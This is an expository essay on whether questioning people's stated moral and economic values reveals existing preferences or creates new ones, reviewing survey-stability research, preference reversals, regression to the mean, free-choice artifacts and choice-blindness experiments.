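# Does Challenging People's Stated Values Reveal Their Real Preferences or Create New Ones?

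## Stated values, real preferences and three views of how they relate

Pollsters, economists, psychologists and doctors all ask people what they value, and all find that the answers change when someone questions them. The questioning may help people discover what they already wanted, or it may give them a new preference. Researchers have argued about this since at least the 1960s, more often over surveys and gambles than over morals. Much of the disagreement is about what a person has in mind before anyone asks.

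Suppose an interviewer reads a woman the statement "Doctors should always tell dying patients the truth", and she rates her agreement at 6 out of 7. The interviewer then asks about a frightened old man who has begged his doctor not to tell him. She thinks it over and changes her rating to 3. On one reading, she had always cared more about patients' wishes than about candor, and her first answer was hasty. On another reading, the example of the old man produced the lower rating. If the interviewer had instead asked about a patient who would have spent her last months differently had she known she was dying, the woman might have raised her rating to 7 and felt just as sure of it.

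Her 6 is a *stated value*, meaning what a person says she values or prefers when asked, before any challenge. A *challenge* is any response that asks her to defend, reconsider or revise that answer. It need not be hostile, and here it was a single question. Economists use *preference* to mean a ranking, and standard theory assumes that a person's rankings are complete (she can compare any two options) and transitive (if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C). For a moral statement, her preference is how far she favors one way of acting over another. A preference is *real* if she had it before she was asked, so that her answer could be accurate or inaccurate.

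The difference matters to anyone who acts on the answers, such as a doctor following a patient's wishes, an agency putting a price on a wetland, or a developer training an AI system. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers train a model on people's judgments of its outputs. If another line of questioning would have led the same people to judge differently, it is unclear whose values the training has passed on.

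### Answers with no opinion behind them

The bluntest possibility is that the woman's 6 reflected no opinion. The political scientist Philip Converse raised this possibility in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), using interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the ten in twenty expected if everyone had tossed a coin. On one question, whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business, answers four years apart agreed about as well as answers two years apart. If people had been slowly changing their minds, the answers four years apart should have agreed less. Converse concluded that a small group held firm opinions on the matter and that everyone else answered more or less at random, even though the interviewers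 had told them that nobody needed an opinion on everything. Researchers now call an answer from someone with no opinion on the question a *non-attitude*.

Christopher Achen reanalyzed the same interviews in 1975 and attributed the unstable answers to vague questions, which a person with a settled view may well answer differently on different days. After he corrected statistically for that noise, opinions looked far more stable. But the correction assumes that each person has one underlying position and that every departure from it is error, which is the point in dispute.

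John Zaller and Stanley Feldman (1992) had a different explanation. They asked people to say what was going through their minds as they answered, and many had thoughts on both sides of the issue. On this account, most people have a mix of considerations and answer from whichever ones are on their minds at the time, so their answers vary even though they have many thoughts about the issue. Such an answer expresses a *constructed preference*, one that a person forms while answering, using whatever comes to mind, rather than retrieving it from memory.

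### Preferences that people discover

Achen's view that a settled position lies behind a noisy answer resembles the "discovered preference hypothesis", which the economist Charles Plott proposed in 1996. Plott's hypothesis is that people have well-defined preferences but do not start out knowing them. They "acquire an understanding of what they want through a process of reflection and practice" (Plott, quoted in Tufano 2008, *Are ‘True’ Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*). On this view, early answers contain mistakes that experience removes.

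This does not require a person to have a ready answer to every question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a type of incomplete preference in which the ranking seems to have a gap, but observation, introspection or logical inference would fill it in only one way. If the woman's view of dying patients is like that, the interviewer's question only helped her reach her answer sooner. If careful reflection could have filled the gap in more than one way, her answer depends partly on how she reached it.

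The view also lets economists keep their theory despite experiments that have found many patterns of choice no consistent ranking could produce. Braga and Starmer (2005), in *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis*, explore the idea that these patterns are errors in what people state and that the underlying preferences are intact. Marketing researchers have had a similar debate. In 2008, Itamar Simonson criticized the field's focus on how preferences are constructed and argued for "inherent" preferences, which *The Synthesis of Preference* likens to the economists' notion of a master list of utilities.

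### Preferences that people construct

The psychologist Paul Slovic denies that such a list exists for most hard decisions. His main evidence, reviewed by Slovic himself in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), is the *preference reversal*, which he and Sarah Lichtenstein demonstrated in several studies, one of them on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. They offered gamblers pairs of bets like this one, with chips worth 25 cents each:

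- The P bet: an 11 in 12 chance to win 12 chips, and a 1 in 12 chance to lose 24.
- The $ bet: a 2 in 12 chance to win 79 chips, and a 10 in 12 chance to lose 5.

Both bets pay an average of 9 chips, which is (11 × 12 − 1 × 24)/12 for the P bet and (2 × 79 − 10 × 5)/12 for the $ bet. Each gambler chose one bet and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each of them. The choices split about evenly, but 87% of those who chose the P bet asked a higher price for the $ bet, so they preferred one bet when choosing and the other when pricing. People who stuck to this pattern could pay the experimenters over and over without playing a gamble.

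Slovic's explanation is that people attend to different things when pricing and when choosing. Someone setting a price starts from the amount to win and adjusts it downward, usually too little, while someone choosing looks more at the odds. In line with this, reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the experimenters replaced money with prizes such as a cinema pass or a dinner for two, which translate less directly into a price.

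Another experiment he reviews is closer to moral questions. Researchers described two highway safety programs, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When people were asked to choose between them, 67% chose the program that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the programs equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the program that saved more lives. People need a reason they can give for a choice, and "it saves more lives" is a good one.

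Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman found in 1990 that nearly two-thirds of the reversals they studied came from people overpricing the long-shot bet. "Overpricing" there means only that the price disagreed with the choice, so, as Slovic points out, the finding does not show that the choice is the true preference and the price a distortion of it. He suggests that people may not have a preference until they are asked for one, and borrows a joke from Tversky and Richard Thaler about a baseball umpire who says of his calls, "They ain't nothing till I call them." He limits this claim to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as careers, surgery and the environment.

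Plott himself had tried to eliminate the reversals. In 1979 he and David Grether listed thirteen reasons why they might be irrelevant to economics, including that psychologists had run the experiments, and designed a study to address them, but the reversals persisted. Other researchers later eliminated them in markets with repeated rounds, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. The discovered preference hypothesis predicts that practice will have this effect. But a trader who loses money whenever she contradicts herself has a strong reason to become consistent, and the ranking she ends up with need not be one she had at the start.

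Tufano tested the hypothesis with a drink nobody had a price for, equal parts vinegar and Lucozade, a sweet soft drink. Two hundred students tasted it and then, in 32 groups of five or seven, stated over six rounds how much money they would need to drink more. The middle bid in each group became its price for the round, and everyone in the group saw it. The groups were random, so if practice was teaching the students how much they minded the drink, the groups' average bids should have stayed similar. Instead the averages drifted apart, and the share of variation in bids explained by group membership rose from 17% in the first round to 57% in the last. Bids within each group drew closer together, which would have looked like people discovering their preferences to anyone who watched only one group. This is strong evidence against discovery for one very odd good, though Tufano mentions another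 recent experiment that found no significant pull toward the market price.

### Basic values and the answers people derive from them

Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist who had worked with Slovic and Lichtenstein, took a position between the two in his 1991 article "Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?" He argued that people have settled answers to familiar questions, which they have had time to work out through trial, error and reflection. For other questions, they have only a few basic values, from which they must derive a specific answer when asked. In *Cognitive Processes in Stated Preference Methods*, Fischhoff (2005) divides the task of answering into four parts: specifying the question, understanding its terms, working out a value for that question from more general ones, and expressing the result in public form. The woman in the interview may be firmly committed to both honesty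 and respecting people's wishes, but may never have worked out what the two together imply for a patient who does not want to know.

The best evidence for this view comes from cases where part of an answer holds steady while another part floats. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, describe a study that asked people how serious a loss to society various deaths were, compared with a standard loss of money. One group had a standard of $1,000,000 and another a standard of $10,000. An alcohol-caused death came out at 0.91 times the standard in the first group and 0.89 times in the second, and across 34 causes of death the two sets of averages correlated at 0.94. People agreed closely on which deaths were worse and by what ratio, while the dollar values their answers implied differed by a factor of 100. Gregory and colleagues infer that people hold strong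 values which they do not store in terms of money, so that a survey asking for a dollar figure has to help build one. (These are group averages, however, and a steady average is no guarantee that each respondent would rank the deaths the same way twice.)

They conclude that people who design such surveys should work as architects, who help build preferences, rather than as archaeologists, who uncover them. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999) extended the comparison in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, proposing a "building code" for constructing preferences well. In medicine, *(Re)Conceptualising ‘good’ proxy decision-making for research* (2022) makes a similar distinction, treating personal values as at least minimally stable and preferences as something people construct as they gain information.

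It is unclear how stable basic values are. *Preference Change through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) cites a result from the psychologist Norbert Schwarz. When people picked the most important thing in their lives from a long list, 61.5% chose caring for their children and preparing them for life. When they answered in their own words, only 4.6% said anything similar. Caring for one's children should count as a basic value if anything does. The list may have reminded parents of something too obvious to mention, or it may have supplied the answer, and the percentages alone don't show which.

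### What each view predicts when someone pushes back

Two interviewers might challenge the woman's answer of 6, one by describing the old man who begs not to know and the other by describing the patient who would have spent her last months differently.

If she has a settled preference to discover, both challenges give her a chance to correct a mistake, and with enough reflection she should reach about the same rating whichever one she hears. Her ratings should change most on questions that are new to her and hardly at all on familiar ones. Her revised answer should also be more stable over the next month than her original one would have been.

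If she is constructing her preference, she is using what each interviewer says to form it, so her rating should move toward 3 in one conversation and 7 in the other. The wording of the challenge and the form her reply must take should also matter. A demand for reasons should push her toward whatever is easiest to defend, much as choosing between the highway programs favored the one that saved more lives. The new rating might still last. Johansson and colleagues describe work by Dan Ariely and others in which people thought about digits of their social security number, and those digits then influenced what they would pay for a bottle of wine. Such arbitrary influences can persist because people look back at their earlier choices and act consistently with them. If she has no opinion at all, her rating should wander even when nobody challenges it, and she may go along with either interviewer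 without the change lasting until the next interview.

On Fischhoff's view, the rating should change while her commitments to honesty and to patients' wishes stay the same. A one-sided challenge can still skew her answer, since it brings only one of these commitments to mind. If an interviewer raises both, she should give roughly the same answer whatever the order of the cases, provided she has some settled sense of which commitment matters more here. If she has none, her basic values don't settle the question, and she will have to construct that part of the answer too.

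## How to tell a revealed preference from a created one

People change their answers to moral questions even when nobody argues with them. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five. About a week later, they presented the same dilemmas with only the characters' names changed. On a seven-point scale, 49% of the ratings changed and 14% crossed the midpoint, from favoring the sacrifice to opposing it or the reverse. Only one participant in twenty gave the same six ratings both times.

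Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, found similar wavering on a different task. They asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney, and repeated six of the pairs over three to five sessions. Depending on the pair, people changed their choice 6% to 20% of the time, and they did so more often when some characteristics favored one patient and some favored the other. So if an interviewer questions 100 people and finds a week later that 14 have changed sides, the questioning may have had no effect on them.

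### Regression to the mean

Unchallenged answers also tend to move in a predictable direction. Extreme answers usually come back less extreme, a pattern called *regression to the mean*. Suppose people rate a statement from 0 to 10 on two occasions. The average is 5 both times, the ratings are equally spread out both times, and the correlation between the two sets is 0.7. The best straight-line prediction of a person's second rating is then:

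second rating = average + correlation × (first rating − average)

For someone who first said 8, this gives 5 + 0.7 × (8 − 5) = 7.1. For someone who first said 2, it gives 2.9. Both answers move toward 5 even though nobody has challenged either person. This happens because most people's usual answer is near 5, so more of the people who said 8 usually say 7 than usually say 9. When they all answer again, the chance departures from their usual answers don't repeat.

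If the two sets of ratings differ in spread, the correlation has to be multiplied by the ratio of their standard deviations. *Imprecision Can Promote Illusions of Understanding* works through an example with parents and children who both average 68.2 inches in height, with standard deviations of 2 and 2.8 inches and a correlation of 0.5. The multiplier is 0.5 × 2.8/2 = 0.7, so a parent of 70.2 inches, one standard deviation above average, should have a child of about 69.6 inches, half a standard deviation above average.

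Regression to the mean can produce large changes on its own. Linden (2013), in *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives*, looked at chronically ill members of a health plan during two years when the plan had no program for them. The fifth with the highest costs in the first year averaged $20,000 to $27,000 that year, depending on their illness, and $7,000 to $10,000 the next. If a program for these patients had started between the two years, the whole drop could have been mistaken for its effect.

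Challengers are in the same position as the people who run such programs, because they usually argue against whatever the person has just said. They argue high raters down and low raters up, and both groups would have drifted that way anyway. Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology*, demonstrated this with a conformity experiment in which the participants saw no group ratings. Thirteen students rated the attractiveness of 280 faces from 1 to 8. After each rating, the researchers told them that the average rating from 200 other students was on the screen but would not be visible to them. The computer had assigned each face a made-up group rating, up to three points above or below the student's own. When the students rated the faces again half an hour later, their ratings had moved toward these unseen group ratings.

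A face rated 8 could not receive a higher group rating, so the faces with "lower" group ratings were mostly ones the student had rated highly. Once Yu and Chen compared only faces with similar first ratings, the conformity disappeared. Thirteen students is a tiny sample, but the result follows from how the computer assigned the ratings and would be hard to avoid in a larger one. Researchers can correct for this by deciding at random, without looking at the first answer, who hears which challenge and who hears none. All the groups then regress by the same amount, which can be measured in the unchallenged group.

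The woman who heard about the frightened old man lowered her rating from 6 to 3. If the average rating were 4 and the correlation between first and second ratings were 0.66, as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found for their dilemmas, people who start at 6 should average about 5.3 the next time. Her drop was much larger, but 5.3 is an average over many people, and some of them would have dropped to 3 without hearing about the old man. Her case alone therefore can't settle whether hearing about him caused the change.

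A baseline also doesn't explain the changes it is used to measure. As their sessions went on, some participants in Keswani and colleagues' study based their decisions on fewer of the patients' characteristics. They may have been getting tired or working out what they cared about. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell which from a record of choices, however long, without some information about people's reasons.

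### When a choice passes for a change of mind

Psychologists overlooked a similar problem for half a century. In 1956 Jack Brehm introduced what became known as the free-choice experiment. A participant ranks or rates a set of objects, chooses between two that she ranked or rated similarly, and then ranks or rates the whole set again. On average the chosen object rises and the rejected one falls, and psychologists call the total movement *spread*. The standard explanation was *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of holding thoughts that conflict with each other or with what one has done. A person who has given up a poster she liked feels better if she decides it wasn't so good. If that is right, people create a preference in every such experiment.

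Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, argued that spread would appear even if nobody's preferences changed. Their argument goes like this:

1. Jane and John each rank fifteen items. Both put one item 7th and another 9th. Rankings are a little haphazard, so the order of two neighboring items may not match what the person really prefers.
2. Each now chooses between the two. Jane takes her 7th item and John takes his 9th.
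3. The choices are new information. Jane probably did prefer her 7th item. John probably liked his 9th item more, compared with his 7th, than his ranking suggested.
4. Both rank the items again, with new random slips. John's 9th item will tend to rise and his 7th to fall, because his first ranking was probably off. Jane's two items will tend to stay in order or move further apart.
5. The experimenter counts any movement toward the chosen item as spread. The average comes out positive, and neither Jane nor John has had a change of heart.

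About a quarter of participants choose as John did. Some researchers dropped them and compared the rest with a control group that never chose. This didn't solve the problem, because the control group also included people who would have chosen as John did, and nobody could identify them.

A choice can reveal an existing preference but appear to have created it. In a 2007 experiment by Louisa Egan, Laurie Santos and Paul Bloom, four-year-olds chose between two stickers, A and B, that they had rated equally. A child who took A then chose between B and a third equally rated sticker, C. Children picked B only 37% of the time, compared with 53% when the experimenter had handed them A. Rejecting B may have made it less appealing, but slight preferences that the ratings missed could also explain the result. Of the six possible orders of preference, three rank A above B (A-B-C, A-C-B and C-A-B). B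 beats C in only one of those, so children whose preferences never changed should pick B about a third of the time, which is close to the 37% observed.

Chen and Risen tested the argument by having eighty students rank fifteen art prints twice. Half the students chose between their 7th and 9th prints before the second ranking. The other half chose after it and had not known that a choice was coming. In this second group, the prints students later chose had already gained a total of 1.75 places on the ones they later rejected, which the choice could not have caused. The gain was 2.20 places among students who chose before reranking, and the difference between the groups was well within chance. In a further experiment, the researchers promised a hundred students the print they picked, to make the choice matter more. The gain was then 1.94 places for those who chose first and 0.94 for those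 who chose last, a difference that just missed the usual standard of significance. Under Brehm's method, the full 1.94 places would have counted as an effect of choosing, but about half that gain appeared among students who had not yet chosen.

Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, reproduced the artifact on a computer. They gave simulated participants fixed preferences, added random noise to their ratings, and ran the experiment 10,000 times. Spread appeared, and it was larger for difficult choices than for easy ones, just as dissonance theory predicts. (Chen and Risen also offered a mathematical proof. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (2015), showed that the theorem is wrong as stated, though it can be rescued in a particular case. Neither the simulation nor the art prints depend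 on it.)

A researcher can misread a concession in the same way as a choice of print. Suppose an interviewer asks people who endorse a statement "Are you sure?" and notes who backs down. A month later, those who backed down rate the statement lower than those who stood firm. The question may have weakened their commitment, or only revealed that it was already weak. To find out what the question did, he has to compare everyone he asked with everyone he didn't, without sorting people by how they reacted.

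### Does choosing change preferences after all?

Choosing does seem to change preferences, though by less than psychologists had thought. When Izuma and Murayama pooled the four suitable studies that had corrected for the artifact, they found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier review of conventional studies. Many more corrected studies followed, and Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman combined 43 of them, with 2,191 participants, in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (2021). The average effect was 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), and they found no sign that journals had inflated it by leaving failed studies unpublished.

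One way to remove the artifact is to give people a choice that cannot reveal their preferences. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?* (2010), Tali Sharot and colleagues had people choose between pairs of vacation destinations that supposedly flashed on a screen for two milliseconds. The screen actually showed strings of nonsense letters. People later gave higher ratings to the destinations they believed they had chosen, but ratings did not rise when a computer had chosen for them. The design is clean, although Izuma and Murayama point out that the result was significant only on the more lenient, one-sided test.

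Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) looked for the same effect with real money in *Does choice change preferences?* and did not find it. They used eight target lotteries, one of which paid £4.70 with a 32% chance and £1.50 otherwise. Half the participants saw each target paired with something plainly worse, such as the same prizes with a 27% chance of the larger one, and the other half saw it paired with something plainly better. Anyone who prefers more money would choose the target in the first group and reject it in the second, so the researchers could control people's choices without deceiving them. Everyone then chose between each target and a new lottery that was neither plainly better nor plainly worse, such as a 38% chance of £3.70 and £1.70 otherwise. Among the 586 people who had never picked a plainly worse lottery, those who had earlier chosen the targets picked them 6.05 times out of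 eight on average, and those who had earlier rejected them picked them 6.02 times.

This does not contradict the 43 studies. Someone who turns down a plainly worse lottery gives up nothing, so she has nothing to justify to herself, whereas people in most dissonance experiments have to sacrifice something they like. The lotteries also came with every prize and probability spelled out, while people choosing a vacation have to imagine most of what each destination would be like. Moral questions are more like the vacation choices in both respects. The woman who moves from 6 to 3 gives up some of her attachment to candor, and she has to imagine the dying patient for herself. The lottery result is therefore reassuring for economists who study gambles, but it offers little reassurance to anyone who elicits values.

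### What to check after a challenge

People both reveal and create preferences when they choose, so a changed answer alone doesn't show which happened. Five checks can help: whether the new answer lasts, whether it depends on which way the challenger argued, whether other ways of asking produce the same answer, whether it predicts what the person does, and whether she stands by it after learning how she was questioned.

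*Durability* is the easiest to check, since it only takes another interview. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong reasoned that people who change their minds for a reason should mostly stay changed, so they brought 241 of their participants back for a third round. People who had changed a rating between the first two rounds had about three times the odds of changing it in the third as people who had not. That suggests most of the unprompted changes did not come from careful thought. A change that has disappeared a month after a challenge is also poor evidence of discovery, although people sometimes forget a good argument and return to an old habit of thought.

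A change that lasts is harder to interpret. According to PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make*, a later study by Sharot's group found that people still gave higher ratings to destinations three years after choosing them, though not to ones a computer had told them to choose. If so, a preference created in a laboratory can last for years. Izuma and Murayama question this study because participants made the comparison choices three years after the original ones, when their answers may have been more or less noisy, and because the researchers did not report a significant difference between the two conditions at the three-year mark. Older results are mixed. *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes one experiment in which the effect of choosing books held steady for half an hour, and another in which the effect of choosing jobs was gone after ninety minutes. Still, arbitrary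 influences can persist, as with the social security digits that affected what people would pay for wine, so durability cannot establish that a preference already existed.

*Agreement across methods* means getting the same answer from a rating, a choice and a price, or from other questions that should all depend on one preference. The gamblers in Las Vegas failed this test when they chose one bet but put a higher price on the other. The interviewer could test the woman by asking which of two doctors she would rather have, one who tells every patient everything or one who asks first. If she picks the doctor who tells everything, her new rating of 3 may reflect the conversation or the scale more than any settled view. If she picks the doctor who asks first, that is weaker evidence, because she remembers her rating and may want to be consistent. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving each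 method to a different random group, but then they learn only about groups. And if everyone has been through the same challenge, all the methods may show a preference that the challenge produced.

Another check is *prediction of behavior*. If the revised answers are closer to what people wanted, they should predict later decisions better than the original answers do, at least once the challenger has gone and something is at stake. But a newly created preference can guide behavior too. What people did before the challenge is in one respect better evidence, because the challenge cannot have caused it. Chen and Risen had half their students choose last for the same reason. If the woman once asked a doctor to spare her dying father the details, her 3 fits her history better than her 6 did, though she may have been under pressure from her family that day. For people whose answers vary a lot, neither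 answer will predict much. When Keswani and colleagues trained models on each participant's own kidney decisions, the models' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for participants with the least stable answers than for those with the most stable.

The *endorsement* check involves the person most directly. The interviewer tells the woman that he picked the old man's story to lower her rating, tells her the story he would have used to raise it, and asks which answer she stands by. If her 3 depended on not noticing that the story was one-sided, she should now return to her earlier rating. But this question is another challenge and can also influence her answer, since few people like to admit that a stranger talked them into something. People are also unreliable about their own changes of mind. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, 16% of participants said that thinking or talking about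 the dilemmas had changed their minds, but some of those participants had not changed a single rating.

Endorsement also doesn't show that a preference existed before the challenge, since a person can knowingly stand by one she formed ten minutes ago. Her endorsement still gives the preference authority, and a doctor who has to follow her wishes may care more about that than about where the preference came from.

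### Measuring how far the challenger steered people

The check on direction can be turned into a calculation. A researcher randomly assigns people to a challenger who argues that their rating should be higher, a challenger who argues that it should be lower, or no challenger. (Some researchers have run experiments of this kind with chatbots arguing each side.) Everyone answers before and after. Call the average changes in the three groups U, D and C, for up, down and control. Then:

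steering = (U − D) / 2

common shift = (U + D) / 2 − C

*Steering* is the part of the change that depends on which way the challenger argued. *Common shift* is the part that appears whichever way the challenger argued, beyond the change in the unchallenged group. Here are two invented examples, with ratings on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Invented example | Argued up | Argued down | No challenge | Steering | Common shift |
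|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People follow the challenger | +12 | −8 | +1 | 10 | 1 |
| People move the same way regardless | +9 | +7 | +1 | 1 | 7 |

When people follow the challenger, steering is (12 + 8)/2 = 10 and common shift is (12 − 8)/2 − 1 = 1. A researcher who used only the upward challenger would have seen ratings rise by 12 points and might have concluded that people care more than they first admit. When people move the same way regardless of the challenger's direction, steering is (9 − 7)/2 = 1 and common shift is (9 + 7)/2 − 1 = 7. This second pattern is closer to what the discovery view predicts. Regression to the mean does not distort either figure, because random assignment makes it equal across all three groups and the subtractions cancel it.

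Detecting a small amount of steering or common shift takes a large sample. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points and each group has 200 people, the 95% margin of error is about 2 points for steering and 3.4 points for common shift. The margin for common shift is wider because it also includes the uncertainty in the control group. If either estimate is 1 point, the true value could easily be zero. Averages can also hide movement. If half of a group goes up by 20 points and the other half goes down by 20, the average change is zero. For this reason, some researchers who study deliberation also look at the rank correlation between first and second answers.

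Low steering does not prove that people discovered a preference they already had, because both challengers may share a bias. The stories of the frightened old man and of the patient who would have used her last months differently both encourage the woman to judge honesty by what the patient would have wanted. If ratings fall in both groups, people may have discovered that patients' wishes matter most to them, or both interviewers may have taught them to look at the question that way. An interviewer who talked about a doctor's duty never to lie might have led them to a different answer. Being questioned at all can have a similar effect to a shared bias. Many people will take any challenge as a hint that their answer was too strong and move toward the middle, so if most of them started high, ratings will fall in both groups.

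Unequal arguments cause a different problem. Suppose the upward challenger raises ratings by 14 points, the downward challenger persuades nobody, and the control group's ratings don't change. Steering and common shift both come out at 7, even though only one of the challenged groups moved. The formulas cannot distinguish a general effect of being questioned from the effect of one side having the better argument. Using several challengers on each side helps, and so does adding a group that spends the same time thinking about the question without hearing any argument.

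People may have had a preference beforehand even if a challenge strongly steers their answers, since on Fischhoff's view a one-sided challenge can skew the answers of people with firm basic values. A researcher can check for this by adding a group that hears both challenges in random order. If the order makes little difference, the one-sided challenges were probably hiding a settled view.

### The judge's own morals

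Whoever interprets these results must decide whether people discovered what they valued or were talked into it, and the interpreter's own moral views may affect that decision. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014), in *Value Judgments and the True Self*, found that people tend to think of the "true self", the deepest and most authentic part of a person, as good. Observers are inclined to say that the true self has emerged when someone changes for the better, and more inclined to attribute the change to outside influence when it is for the worse.

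Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two of the original experiments with 803 Americans. The study was a registered report, so reviewers approved the plan before data collection began. Participants read about people who had changed, for example from a neglectful parent to a caring one or the reverse, and rated on a nine-point scale how true each person was now being to their deepest self. Ratings averaged 6.81 for changes for the better, 5.23 for changes for the worse, and 5.74 for morally neutral changes, such as switching between preferring cats and preferring dogs. The effect was somewhat smaller than in the original, accounting for about 22% of the relevant variation in ratings compared with 33%. It also did not hold for every story. Participants rated people who became worse romantic partners about as true to themselves as people who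 became better ones.

Liberals and conservatives disagreed about which changes were for the better. Liberals gave an average of 6.11 to changes in a liberal direction, such as coming to support environmental protection after denying global warming, and 4.89 to changes in a conservative direction, such as an atheist becoming religious. Conservatives gave 5.57 to the liberal changes and 6.63 to the conservative ones. This difference accounted for 35% of the relevant variation in the replication, compared with about 4% in the original study. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) uses the same belief to explain why people's own moral judgments affect what they think somebody else values.

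The participants were judging imaginary strangers who had changed how they lived, which is a bigger change than revising a number on a survey. But people could easily fall into the same habit with survey answers. Two interviewers could read the same transcript and explain the woman's 3 differently. One who thinks that patients' wishes should come first will be inclined to see it as what she believed all along, while one who thinks doctors must never deceive will be inclined to say that a sad story about an old man swayed her. It would help if they agreed beforehand on what pattern of steering, durability and endorsement would count as discovery, and if whoever applied that standard could not see which way the ratings had moved.

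## Reading people's answers back to them: the choice blindness experiments

Before an interviewer can challenge an answer, he usually has to repeat it. Suppose a woman rates her agreement with "Doctors should always tell dying patients the truth" at 6 out of 7, but the interviewer misreads his notes and thinks she rated it at 2. "So you don't think doctors should always tell the truth?" he asks. She could correct him, but she could also explain that some patients would rather not know, and a week later rate her agreement at 3.

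Psychologists at Lund University in Sweden have spent years deliberately misreporting people's choices back to them. In an experiment that Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published in 2005, participants looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to swap in the other photograph. Participants objected on only 13% of these trials, according to *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025), which disputes the usual interpretation of the result. On most of the other swapped trials, they gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

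*Choice blindness* is psychologists' term for failing to notice that someone has swapped your earlier choice or answer for another. People who then explain the swapped choice as if it were their own are *confabulating*, which means sincerely giving reasons that can't be the real ones. For example, a man who picked one woman's photograph can't have picked it because he liked the other woman's smile.

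### Reversing answers to moral questions

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) used the same method to test moral opinions, which most people care about more than which of two strangers they find more attractive. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate twelve statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Half the participants rated general principles, such as whether protecting citizens' personal integrity matters more than promoting their welfare. The other half rated controversies then in the Swedish news, such as whether the law should forbid the government from monitoring email and internet traffic on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

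The two-page survey was on a clipboard. On the first page, some of the statements were on a lightly glued slip of paper, which hid a second set of statements with the opposite meaning. When a participant folded that page over the back of the clipboard to continue, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and came off. When she turned back, her ratings were unchanged, but the opposite statements had replaced the ones on the slip. A participant who had given an 8 to forbidding surveillance now appeared to have given an 8 to permitting it.

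The experimenter asked each participant to read three answers aloud, two of them reversed, and explain them. To prevent misunderstandings, the experimenter also put each answer into words ("so you do agree that..."). The researchers counted a reversal as detected if the participant corrected it on the spot or said afterward that something had seemed wrong. Even so, participants detected only 44% of the reversals of principles and 50% of those on current issues, and 69% of participants accepted at least one of their two reversals.

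Participants missed reversals even of fairly strong opinions. The undetected reversals moved ratings by an average of 4.4 points, for example from about 7 to about 3. Participants detected more reversals when their original rating was extreme, but they still missed 31.4% of reversals when that rating was a 1 or a 9. Reversing an extreme rating also changed it more, turning a 9 into a 1 but a 6 into a 4. People with strong opinions may therefore have noticed more often partly because the change was bigger.

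Many participants also argued for the reversed positions they had accepted. Three raters read transcripts of the explanations, without knowing the participants' ratings, and judged what position each one supported. When participants had accepted a reversal, the raters' judgments correlated with the reversed rating at 0.71, compared with 0.59 for unaltered answers. In at least one explanation, 53% of the participants argued against their original view clearly enough that all three raters agreed they had done so.

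### How long the changes last

Hall and his colleagues told participants about the trick straight away, so they could not find out whether the new opinions would have lasted. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues waited a week before telling theirs in a 2018 study, *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*. Participants recruited on the Lund campus used a tablet to mark how far they agreed with twelve political proposals, on a line from 0 to 100. The tablet then showed them four of their answers, two of which it had moved to the other side of the midpoint. Half the participants only read each statement aloud and said what their answer was, while the other half also explained their answer. Everyone could change an answer by pressing a button. They rated the same proposals on paper a few minutes later and again about a week later.

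The first experiment had 140 participants, who accepted 52% of the alterations. The second had 232, who accepted 50%. The table shows how many answers were later on the opposite side of the midpoint from the participant's original answer. The last row is a weighted average of the first two.

| Type of answer | Experiment 1, minutes later | Experiment 1, a week later | Experiment 2, minutes later | Experiment 2, a week later |
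|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered, and the participant accepted it | 73% | 41% | 67% | 47% |
| Altered, but the participant corrected it | 10% | 10% | 6% | 8% |
| Not altered | 11% | 12% | 13% | 17% |
| All altered answers | 43% | 26% | 36% | 27% |

The first row overstates the false record's effect because participants tended to accept alterations to answers they were less sure of, and some of those answers might have crossed the midpoint anyway. Comparing only the accepted alterations with untouched answers sorts people by how they reacted, the same mistake that misled researchers in the free-choice experiments. But the tablet chose which answers to alter at random, so all the altered answers can fairly be compared with all the untouched ones. A week later, 26% of the altered answers in the first experiment were on the opposite side of the midpoint, compared with 12% of the untouched ones.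 In the second experiment, the figures were 27% and 17%. So the false record reversed roughly one altered answer in ten for at least a week, even though the experimenters never argued for the new position.

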